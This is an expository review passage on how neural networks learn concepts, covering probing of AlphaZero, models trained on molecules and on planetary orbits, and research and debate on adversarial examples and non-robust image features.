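Without changing the network, the researchers fitted the probe's weights w and constant b to about 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushes most of these weights to zero. They then tested the probe on 30,000 other positions. For a concept that comes in degrees, the score is r², the share of the concept's variation that the probe explains.

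A chess position determines the value of every such concept, so the information is always present in some form. A good probe score shows that this information is easy to extract from a layer. To check that training was responsible, McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to the raw input and to an untrained network.

Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores positions on properties such as mobility and king safety. The researchers programmed another 116, such as whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. Probes recovered many of the concepts from AlphaZero's network, at least in part. In a longer preprint with the same title, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) reported that after 64,000 of a million training steps, a probe halfway through the network predicted Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75. For many concepts,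 probe accuracy was low until about 32,000 steps and then rose rapidly. AlphaZero adopted standard opening moves during the same period.

These scores show that human concepts can be recovered from a layer, but not that the network singles them out. If one probe can recover king safety and another can recover mobility, a third can recover "king safety minus three times mobility", which is not a concept chess players use. McGrath and colleagues also warn that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept, and that the rest of the network may not use what the probe finds.

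The piece values are better evidence because they come from the network's output. The researchers predicted AlphaZero's estimate of the result from the difference between the two sides in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights for each piece in this prediction were close to the conventional values, in which a queen is worth nine pawns. The researchers supplied the piece types, but AlphaZero learned their values only from play. The balance of pieces affected its estimates early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later.

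Separate training runs of AlphaZero developed the concepts in much the same way but didn't always choose the same moves. At one point in the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, two of four runs gave about 90% probability to a knight move, while the other two gave it less than 8% and favoured a pawn move. Many experts consider the two moves equally good. Human players began with a strong preference for one first move and tried more over the centuries, whereas AlphaZero began with all 20 first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down.

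Probes had little success recovering some human concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. As AlphaZero became stronger, Stockfish's score for threats first became easier to recover and then harder. Some of these mismatches may arise because the two programs divide the work differently between evaluating a position and searching ahead. In 12 of the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong, the probe rated White's chances much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. AlphaZero's network apparently accounts for the coming capture in its evaluation, while Stockfish handles it through search.

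McGrath and colleagues also broke the layers down into recurring patterns without using a list of concepts, but they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Their list of human concepts seems to cover mainly what the network computes in its early layers.

### Concepts missing from human games

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts without such a list. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction v in a layer such that

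v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the chosen line and z⁻ from a rejected one. Whatever v measures is therefore higher along the chosen plan. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.) As in probing, they preferred directions with few non-zero numbers.

They kept only the directions that passed two filters. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. A concept passed if this version learned more from those positions than from random ones. This filter removed 97.6% of the directions. To test for novelty, they tried to reconstruct each direction from the representations of positions in human games and from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept the directions they could reconstruct better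 from AlphaZero's games, which removed 27.1% of those remaining.

The novelty filter relies on how AlphaZero represents human games, so it could count an idea as new when grandmasters know it but seldom have a chance to use it. Schut and colleagues therefore also tested the concepts on people.

Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thank them in an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, without any description of the concept, and finally tried new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

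| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct on new puzzles after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But with eight gains, three ties and two losses, an average of 0.85 implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than reported.

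The grandmasters may also have learned more generally to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level already do this. A second group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the study used this kind of control only for the student network.

In a puzzle illustrating one of the novel concepts, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later for a bishop and a knight. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's calculations, and two of four new ones afterwards. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear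 exactly what the puzzles have in common. If the gain is real, the grandmaster could extend the category to new cases without being able to define it, which is what Goodman required of a projectible predicate.

Players already knew parts of the concept, such as provoking a weakness, and an analysis of the concept's direction linked it to familiar ideas such as gaining space. AlphaZero's priorities often differed from those of human players. In one concept that a grandmaster failed to learn, AlphaZero played for space while behind in material, a situation in which people would usually make the king safe first.

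Schut and colleagues suggest several reasons for such differences. People tire, have limited time and often choose moves that will trouble a human opponent. AlphaZero trained against itself and received no extra reward for winning quickly. Some of its unfamiliar concepts may therefore suit its training objective and computing power rather than reflect something about chess that any strong player should have found. To count as natural for the data, these concepts would also have to appear in other strong players, but the student was only an earlier version of the same program.

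### Networks trained on molecules and materials

Unlike the rules of chess, the behavior of atoms does not depend on people. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 networks that process molecules, crystals or proteins. Some receive a molecule as a line of text, such as "CCO" for ethanol, while others receive the positions of its atoms in space. Many had learned to predict energies and forces, which are physical quantities rather than categories.

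The researchers used four measures. One is a version of CKA restricted to near neighbours. Distance correlation uses the distances between all pairs of items. Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of variables needed to describe how a network's points are spread. Information imbalance estimates which of two representations contains more of the other's information.

Networks that received the same kind of input mostly agreed closely. Agreement between text-based and position-based networks was lower, but higher than any Huh and colleagues had found between images and captions. The small molecules in this comparison were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so a string listing a molecule's atoms and bonds works like an almost complete caption for its shape. For proteins, agreement between sequence-based and structure-based networks was nearly twice as high as for the best comparable pairs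 for small molecules.

Networks that predicted the energies of materials more accurately also had representations closer to those of the most accurate network. One exception was MACE-OFF, which predicted the energies of small molecules well but had an unusual representation. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that it had learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules. MACE-OFF also did much worse than the leading network on a more varied chemical test, which supports their interpretation. Their reasoning would be circular if agreement with the leading network were the only standard, since any original solution would then count as a failure.

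On structures like those in their training data, weak networks formed representations that differed from one another, and networks with the same training data were more alike than networks with the same architecture. The pattern reversed when the researchers tested networks trained mostly on crystals on large, complex molecules. Nearly all the networks predicted energies poorly, yet their representations were more similar than before by measures that cover the whole representation. The representations had collapsed into similar ones that lacked information needed to describe the molecules, and they were now most alike in networks with the same architecture.

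Here the networks agreed because they were missing the same things, which illustrates the worry that similar instruments produce similar artefacts. An alignment score alone would not have revealed the failure, but the researchers could recognise it because they also had the correct energies. Studies of dogs and chairs have no such independent check, since people supply the correct answers.

In the comparison on small molecules, agreement also depended partly on design choices. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, and some networks have this symmetry built in. In one family, versions that were pushed towards the symmetry in training agreed strongly with those networks, while the other versions agreed only weakly. The designers therefore contributed an assumption, but it is true of molecules, and a non-human chemist would have reason to make it too. The study also compared similarity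 structures rather than categories, so the shared structure may not separate acids from alcohols, for example.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

A network that predicts well has not necessarily learned the concepts scientists would use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving round a sun. It learned to predict the next position from the earlier ones, with an r² above 0.9999 on new solar systems.

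In Newton's mechanics, the future of such a system depends on its state, meaning the masses of the bodies and their relative positions and velocities. To test whether the transformer relied on this state, Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe. Researchers using it train the network further on a small new task and examine how it generalises, whereas an ordinary probe tests whether a quantity can be read from a representation.

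The board game Othello is a simpler example. Suppose games A and B reach the same board by different moves, and game C reaches another board. The researchers assign each board a 0 or a 1 at random, train the network on a few examples and record its answers for other games. They repeat this with many assignments. If the network treats the board as the state, A and B should always get the same answer, while the answer for C should vary independently. One score measures how consistently the network gives the same answer for the same board, and another measures how well it distinguishes different boards. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

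A transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained but otherwise identical transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Even so, the trained networks' top choice was a legal move about 90% of the time. They tended to treat different boards as the same if those boards allowed the same next moves, which is enough for predicting legal moves but not for tasks such as working out who has more pieces.

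For the orbits, the researchers created 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of Newton's state. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They also trained it to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas then fitted the predicted forces in five random samples of solar systems, and found a different law for each. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)). The same program recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that had received the true state.

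The comparison was not entirely fair. A planet's mass hardly affects its path round a much heavier sun, so the orbits contain little information about it, while the comparison model received it directly. But this can't explain the whole failure, because three of the five formulas omit the distance from the sun, which can be calculated from the coordinates.

This resembles the problem of green and grue, because two sets of predicates fit the same observations and differ elsewhere. The transformer's predicates worked outside its training data for orbits in new solar systems, but failed when the task changed from predicting a planet's position to predicting the force on it. A predicate can therefore be projectible for one kind of prediction and not for another.

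*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the failure to missing inductive biases. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the transformer had to learn from the data that neighbouring bins are close together. The 2026 paper adds three general preferences, for smoothness in space, for stability and for relying on the recent past, and finds that they are enough for a transformer to learn a correct model of the motion. Which model it learns depends on how much of the past orbit it receives. This makes sense because a network with a long stretch of orbit can fit a curve to it, as Kepler did, while one with only the last few positions has to work out how the motion is changing.

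None of these preferences contains the law of gravity. So a learner with a few general assumptions can find the concept of force, though not every learner that predicts accurately will.

### What people still supplied

These networks had no human labels to copy, but people still chose what the networks should learn, how to describe each input and, in most cases, which concepts to look for.

| Network | Training goal | Description of the input | What researchers looked for |
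|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Winning at chess | A separate grid for each type of piece, with castling rights and repetitions | Listed human concepts, then unlisted ones |
| Networks for matter | Often energies and forces from an approximate theory | Text, atomic positions or protein sequences | Agreement between networks |
| Orbit transformer | The next position | Coordinates in 7,000 bins | Newton's state and force law |

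Of the three cases, people contributed most to the chess concepts. AlphaZero had to discover how much queens are worth, but it didn't have to discover queens themselves, because the rules define them and its input represents them on their own grid. Their value may be natural for the data, but the data come from a game that people invented.

The training goal also helps explain which concepts appeared. A player that ignores the value of its pieces loses, so AlphaZero's training strongly favored learning it. A network can predict orbits very accurately without representing force, as the transformer apparently did. This fits Zhai and colleagues' argument that a representation keeps the patterns its training context preserves. A human concept therefore isn't necessarily arbitrary just because a network lacks it, since the task may not have required it.

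Researchers could better test whether networks learn a concept like force by training several of them on different consequences of gravity, such as orbits, tides and falling objects. They could then look for quantities that recur across the networks, without specifying Newton's quantities in advance. If something like force appeared in most of the networks, neither a shared label nor a single task would explain it.

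## Experiments on predictive image features that people cannot see

Networks that learn from chess positions or crystals do so without labels from people, so we would expect some of what they learn to be unfamiliar to us. Networks trained on labelled photographs can also learn patterns that people don't notice, even when they give the same answers as people. Much of the evidence for this comes from adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer.

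### Small changes that fool many networks

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong answer. They always found one, and it was hardly visible. Such changes made one network classify a variety of photographs as ostriches.

Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than changes designed to fool it. On handwritten digits, with brightness measured from 0 to 1, noise with a typical size of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified about half of them correctly. Changes designed to fool the network, with a typical size of only 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero.

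*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explained how such small changes can matter so much. Suppose part of a network adds up 3,072 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and we change each pixel by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the total rises by 1.2. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel out and the total typically moves by about 0.02.

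More surprisingly, the same altered images also fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues divided 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained a network on each. They then altered test digits to fool the first network. The second network got only about 6% of these digits wrong, so the transfer was far from complete. When they enlarged the changes to a typical size of 0.1, it got 43% wrong, compared with less than 3% for random noise of the same size. If the weakness were an accident of one network's training, a network trained on different examples should not have shared it.

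### Useful features and robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that faint patterns in photographs predict the labels. If so, separately trained networks would learn similar patterns, and a change that reverses such a pattern would fool all of them.

Their definitions cover the case of two classes, with the label y equal to 1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label. With E for the average over the data, this means that for some ρ above zero,

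E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

A feature is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst change δ from some permitted set, such as all changes below a certain size. For some γ above zero,

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor robust features.

An invented example shows how a feature can be useful without being robust. Half the pictures in a collection show dogs (y = 1) and half show cats (y = −1), and each contains a patch of 400 pixels. The patch's average brightness is typically 0.1 above the overall mean in dog pictures and 0.1 below it in cat pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class. The patch also contains a faint pattern. In dog pictures, the first 200 pixels are 0.005 lighter and the other 200 are 0.005 darker, and in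 cat pictures these are reversed. Each pixel also varies independently by about 0.1, twenty times as much as the pattern, so people can't see the pattern. But if we add up the first 200 pixels and subtract the rest, the pattern contributes 2 in dog pictures and −2 in cat pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.

Either feature alone classifies 84% of the pictures correctly. Now suppose every pixel may change by up to 0.01.

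| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness after the worst change |
|---|---|---|
| Average brightness of the patch | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Faint pattern | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The change can lower the average brightness by only 0.01, which hardly matters. But it can lower the pattern's total by 400 × 0.01 = 4, from 2 to −2 in a typical dog picture, so the pattern indicates the wrong class 84% of the time. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) derives a general rule for features that are weighted sums of pixels. The worst change lowers a feature's usefulness by the size of the permitted change times the feature's sensitivity. In this example, the sensitivity is about 7 for the brightness and 141 for the pattern.

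### A training set made from a robust network's features

To test whether vulnerability depends on the data, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They started with a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which each training image is altered in the worst permitted way and the network learns to classify it correctly anyway. For each original image, they took another image at random and adjusted it until the robust network's second-to-last layer represented both in nearly the same way. They gave the adjusted image the original's label. (Feather and colleagues made their metamers in much the same way, but started from noise.)

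They then trained a new network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The table gives accuracy on the original test images. An attack of size 0.5, spread evenly over an image, changes each value by just over two of the 256 brightness steps.

| Training method and images | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
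|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images made with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images made with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images can therefore make a network fairly robust. But the procedure does not seem to have removed non-robust features completely. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a stronger attack, which could change every pixel value by up to eight brightness steps. The new network's accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks seemed to exploit non-robust features that the new network had learned from the supposedly robust images. Crawford and colleagues think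 this happened because robust features can be built from many non-robust ones.

### Pictures that look mislabelled

The second experiment tests non-robust features more directly, by making them the only useful guide to the labels.

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and alter the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
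3. Label the altered image with the target class. A person would see a picture of a dog with the label "frog", for example.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes in two ways. In random relabelling, each image's target was random. In fixed relabelling, all images in a class had the same target, so every dog was labelled "frog" and every cat "deer". They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

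| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Both new networks did far better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected from guessing, although nearly all their training images would look mislabelled to a person. The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret because its classes are equally large, whereas 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories in the other dataset are kinds of dog.

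Fixed relabelling gave lower scores, but it is the harder test and the better evidence. With random relabelling, an image's visible content is initially unrelated to its new label, but the alteration may add a faint trace of the target class's visible features, and a network could learn from that. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this by training a simple classifier on the randomly relabelled set using only ten robust features. The classifier scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so visible features could account for a good part of the 63.3%.

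Fixed relabelling makes visible features misleading, because a network that learned to recognise dogs by their shape would call dogs in ordinary pictures frogs. Goh's classifier scored only 6.8% after training on this set, which is below chance. The new network's 43.7% must therefore come mainly from features that the small alterations had reversed. It gave the label that training had paired with the visible content (such as "frog" for a dog) only 16.2% of the time.

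When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to alter the images, these two figures became 5.8% and 65.5%. Small changes could not reverse the features that the robust network used, so the new network learned the visible features with the wrong labels. The researchers also tested the original result on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images. Accuracy was 44% after fixed relabelling and 55% after random relabelling, so the result probably does not depend on peculiarities of the usual test set.

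Other groups have found the same effect. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% with random relabelling and 33.4% with fixed relabelling on CIFAR-10. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, used random relabelling on five sets of medical images. The new networks reached 59% on tissue images, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on pneumonia images, where guessing would give 50%. Some of this accuracy could again come from traces of visible features. But adversarial training, which discourages the use of non-robust features, lowered accuracy on the tissue images from 89% to 76%, which also suggests that those features help with diagnosis.

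The experiment also offers an explanation for why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on images that had been altered to fool a sixth network and relabelled by a fixed rule. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the sixth network's adversarial examples. This fits the idea that networks share non-robust features. Different networks can therefore rely on the same patterns, even ones that people don't use. Metamers, by contrast, mostly revealed peculiarities of individual networks.

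### A model with two distances

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out a mathematical case in which vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. Each class is a cloud of points with a normal distribution. The clouds have the same shape, given by a table of variances and covariances Σ, and their centres are at μ and −μ. The most accurate classifier gives a point x the label

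sign(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ)

Because it divides by the variances, this classifier measures a change relative to how much the data normally vary in that direction. The attacker's limit is on the change's ordinary length, which stands in for what people notice. If the data vary very little in some direction, a change of short ordinary length can be large by the classifier's measure.

With only two directions, we can follow the effect in numbers. Let the visible direction have centres at 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the faint direction have centres at 0.1 and −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The two are equally informative, because in each the centres are two standard deviations apart. The best classifier uses the sign of

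x₁ + 10x₂

and is right 92% of the time. The centre of the first class, at (1, 0.1), has a score of 2, so lowering x₂ by just over 0.2 changes the answer. A classifier that used only x₁ would require a change of more than 1, but would be right only 84% of the time.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that, in a slightly simplified version of the model, adversarial training finds the correct centres but overestimates the variances. The relative error is greatest where the true variance is smallest. If training allows changes with a typical length of about 0.3, the weights on x₁ and x₂ become roughly equal instead of being in a ratio of 1 to 10. A change to the centre point must then be about 0.8 long to alter the answer, and accuracy falls to 86%. They also prove that, for a given total variance, vulnerability is lowest when the data vary equally in every direction, so that the two distances match.

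Nothing in the data makes ordinary length the right measure of difference between images. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial examples as a "human phenomenon", and conclude that designers who want robust networks will have to build in human assumptions about similarity. Sterkenburg makes a similar point about clustering, where the choice of distance largely determines the groups. But ordinary length only roughly matches human judgments of similarity. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can change its values a great deal, though people would hardly notice.

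### The exchange in *Distill*

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commenters, Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, initially doubted the relabelling result but then independently reproduced it. The disagreements were mostly about how to interpret the result.

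In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples do not involve useful features. He trained ten extra networks and altered each image so that the target network misclassified it but the other ten still classified it correctly. He then repeated the fixed-relabelling experiment. The table shows his results for attacks that limit how much each pixel can change.

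| Result | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Also fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the altered images gives the true label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network gives the label suggested by the visible content | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's altered images fooled almost no other network, and a network trained on them learned almost nothing about the true labels. Even with the standard attack, his new network followed the visible content more often than the invisible patterns, the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues had found. Whether a network relies more on visible or invisible features therefore seems to depend on details such as the type and size of the attack.

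He also showed that tiny changes to an image can fool a network even when the data contain no fragile but useful pattern. Each of his images was nearly all black or nearly all white, and 10% had the wrong label. A simple rule could separate the two kinds even under large changes, but a network trained until it also fitted the wrong labels was vulnerable to tiny changes.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also argued that Nakkiran's result strengthened their explanation of transfer, because a new network also learned nothing from the examples that did not transfer. This reply is convincing, but it implies that the title of their original paper is too strong. Crawford and colleagues later estimated how many adversarial examples come from useful features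 and how many do not by checking whether an attack also changed the answers of four similar networks. When attacks could change each pixel value by at most one brightness step, 64% of the successful ones barely affected the other networks, compared with 0.2% when they could change it by up to eight steps.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the alterations weren't needed. He trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 training images that it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered images reached 49.7% on the normal test. Wallace concluded that the new network learns through the labels what the first one had learned, and that the relabelling experiment is a special case of this. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network can do well only if what it learns from those labels also works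 on real images. For example, if the first network mistakes a horse on grass for a frog, the new one can learn that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often true. They added that Nakkiran's images also had labels matching the first network's answers, yet the new network learned almost nothing from them. This answers the objection, but Wallace was right that the first network is essential to the experiment. That network had learned from human labels which faint patterns go with "frog".

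The definitions held up less well to criticism. Goh showed that a mixture of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one counts as useful and non-robust. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous because every set of data has such features. Engstrom and colleagues accepted Goh's point about the definition but argued that their experiment excludes his case. Fixed relabelling would reverse only the useless part of the mixture and leave the useful part with the wrong label, so a network that learned the useful part would do badly on the test.

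Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation of adversarial examples in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Starting from noise, they generated images that a CIFAR-10 network confidently classified as cats. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in only about 20. If the network's "cat" region fills nearly the whole space of images, every picture of a dog is close to it. The comparison exaggerates the difference between networks and people, because people would also recognize as cats many images that are not in the photograph collection, such as a cat with a little noise added. The explanation is compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues, but it doesn't explain why altered images can teach a new network to classify ordinary ones.

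### Predicting human labels without human features

The fixed-relabelling experiment shows that, within a dataset, some patterns people cannot see predict the labels that people gave. The test images were unaltered and correctly labelled, so these patterns must occur in ordinary photographs. They may come from the animals or be artefacts of how people made the pictures. The experiment doesn't identify any particular pattern.

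The patterns are useful because they help to recover human categories, so a network that relies on them will often label the same unaltered photographs as frogs that people would. The result therefore also does not show that networks divide ordinary photographs into non-human categories. As with metamers, the difference between networks and people becomes clear with specially made images, such as a picture of a dog altered so that the faint patterns indicate a frog.

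## Whether those features are real regularities or artefacts

A faint pattern that helps a network label new photographs of dogs or frogs correctly can't be random noise in the training set, but it may not be a property of the animals shown. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of the artefacts that deep networks produce to decide such cases.

Buckner's argument starts from Goodman's riddle of induction. A non-robust feature supports correct predictions about new photographs, so it is projectible, at least for photographs of that sort. People don't group pictures by it, so the evolved sense of similarity that Quine described gives us no reason to trust it. But Quine expected mature sciences to outgrow that sense, so we can't reject the feature on those grounds either. The question also matters outside image recognition. Buckner speculates that networks predict how proteins fold by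 using patterns that are spread over the whole molecule and that people can't take in. Biologists would then have to decide whether to build on those patterns.

### Noise, signal and artefact

Researchers tend to ask whether such a feature is signal or noise. Buckner adds a third category, artefacts, which can be as predictive as signals but come partly from the instrument or the processing. Examples include lens flare and the Gibbs phenomenon, which occurs when we approximate a repeating signal by adding up smooth waves. If the signal jumps from −1 to 1, the sum overshoots to about 1.18 just beside the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but doesn't lower it. The overshoot therefore shows very precisely where the jump is, even though the signal itself never rises above 1. Buckner also gives an example from a cycling route in Germany, where sunlight flickering through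 the trees of one forest reliably gave him a visual migraine. He had none anywhere else in the country, so seeing the migraine's jagged shapes meant he was in that forest, although the shapes were not part of it.

A feature can be a real regularity even if people can't perceive it. Many birds have a fourth kind of colour-sensitive cell and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. These contrasts may explain which mate a bird chooses, so a biologist would be wrong to dismiss them.

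Buckner proposes three ways to tell real regularities from artefacts. Researchers can trace which design choices produce which features, as engineers did with the checkerboard patterns in early computer-generated images. They can apply very different methods to the same data and see which features recur. Or they can intervene on a feature and see whether anything else changes, since removing an artefact would leave the world as it was.

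We should look for artefacts in the camera as well as in the network. In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, networks classified unaltered photographs, so the useful patterns must have been in the pixels before any network processed them. One objection is that the comparison with migraines therefore fails for these experiments. But patterns in the pixels can still be artefacts, because the lens, sensor and software that produce a photograph can each leave a predictive trace.

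A more serious difficulty is that Buckner makes the distinction depend on our purposes. He does not count the lens flares in J. J. Abrams's *Star Trek* film as artefacts, because Abrams put them there deliberately. A texture from phone software is a nuisance to a zoologist but useful evidence to someone identifying phones. Whether a category is natural for the data shouldn't depend on such purposes. Buckner could reply that his last two tests don't mention purposes, and researchers have since carried out a version of one of them.

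### Four ways of training on the same patterns

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features help networks that learn without labels. This is a fair test of whether the features are natural for the data, because a capable learner should not need labels to find natural features.

They made the training images with Ilyas and colleagues' reconstruction method, which alters a random picture and gives it another picture's label. They trained new networks on these images in four ways: with labels, by contrastive learning, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing added noise (the method behind many image generators). They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's representation and tested it on ordinary photographs. Each score is the classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy reached when a network is trained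 the same way on ordinary photographs. The table gives three of the scores for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories.

| Training method | Images with robust features | Images with non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Removing noise | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Contrastive | 0.78 | 0.07 |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four scores was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of training, rather than real features.

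This experiment put the self-supervised networks at a disadvantage. The visible content of each altered picture was unrelated to its label. Training with labels teaches a classifier to ignore that content, but self-supervised training does not, and the visible content accounts for most of the variation in the pixels. The low scores may therefore show only that strong patterns keep these networks from learning faint ones. In ordinary photographs, the strong and faint patterns usually indicate the same category.

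Another experiment by Li and colleagues mostly avoids this problem, because its images started as random noise and contained no visible object. They adjusted the noise to carry patterns that a self-supervised network responds to, then trained new networks on the adjusted images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%.

| Source of the patterns | New network trained with labels | Contrastive | Filling in patches | Removing noise |
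|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 19% | 60% | 10% | 14% |
| Patch-filling network | 12% | 22% | 22% | 15% |
| Noise-removing network | 14% | 14% | 18% | 31% |

The patterns from a contrastive network were very useful to another contrastive network but nearly useless to a classifier, even though the classifier had labels to learn from. This is better evidence that many faint patterns are specific to a training method.

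Adversarial examples followed the same division. Those made for one classifier also fooled classifiers with other architectures, but they seldom fooled networks trained in other ways. The division is not absolute, though. An attack on the contrastive training objective lowered classification accuracy only from 79% to 70%. A simplified version, without the parts specific to contrastive training, lowered it to 33%, and an attack directly on classification lowered it to below 1%.

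A real feature can also fail this test. Contrastive training often changes a picture's colours at random, which teaches the network to pay less attention to colour, even though colour is not an artefact. The failures therefore show that a capable learner need not recover these patterns. This is evidence against the patterns being natural for the data, but not against their existing in the world.

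### Fine details of visible things

A pattern might be invisible to people only because it is a small part of something they do see. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, give the texture of a dog's nose as an example. They describe such patterns as entangled with robust features, and contrast them with dataset quirks unrelated to the visible object.

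To look for entanglement, they trained networks on images relabelled by Ilyas and colleagues' method, so that only non-robust features reliably predicted the labels. They then tested these networks on images reconstructed from an adversarially trained network, in which only robust features should be informative. A network that had learned only quirks unrelated to the robust features should do no better than chance.

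| Relabelling | CIFAR-10 (guessing: 10%) | Nine ImageNet classes (guessing: about 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21–23% | 24–31% |
| Fixed | 11–14% | 22–24% |

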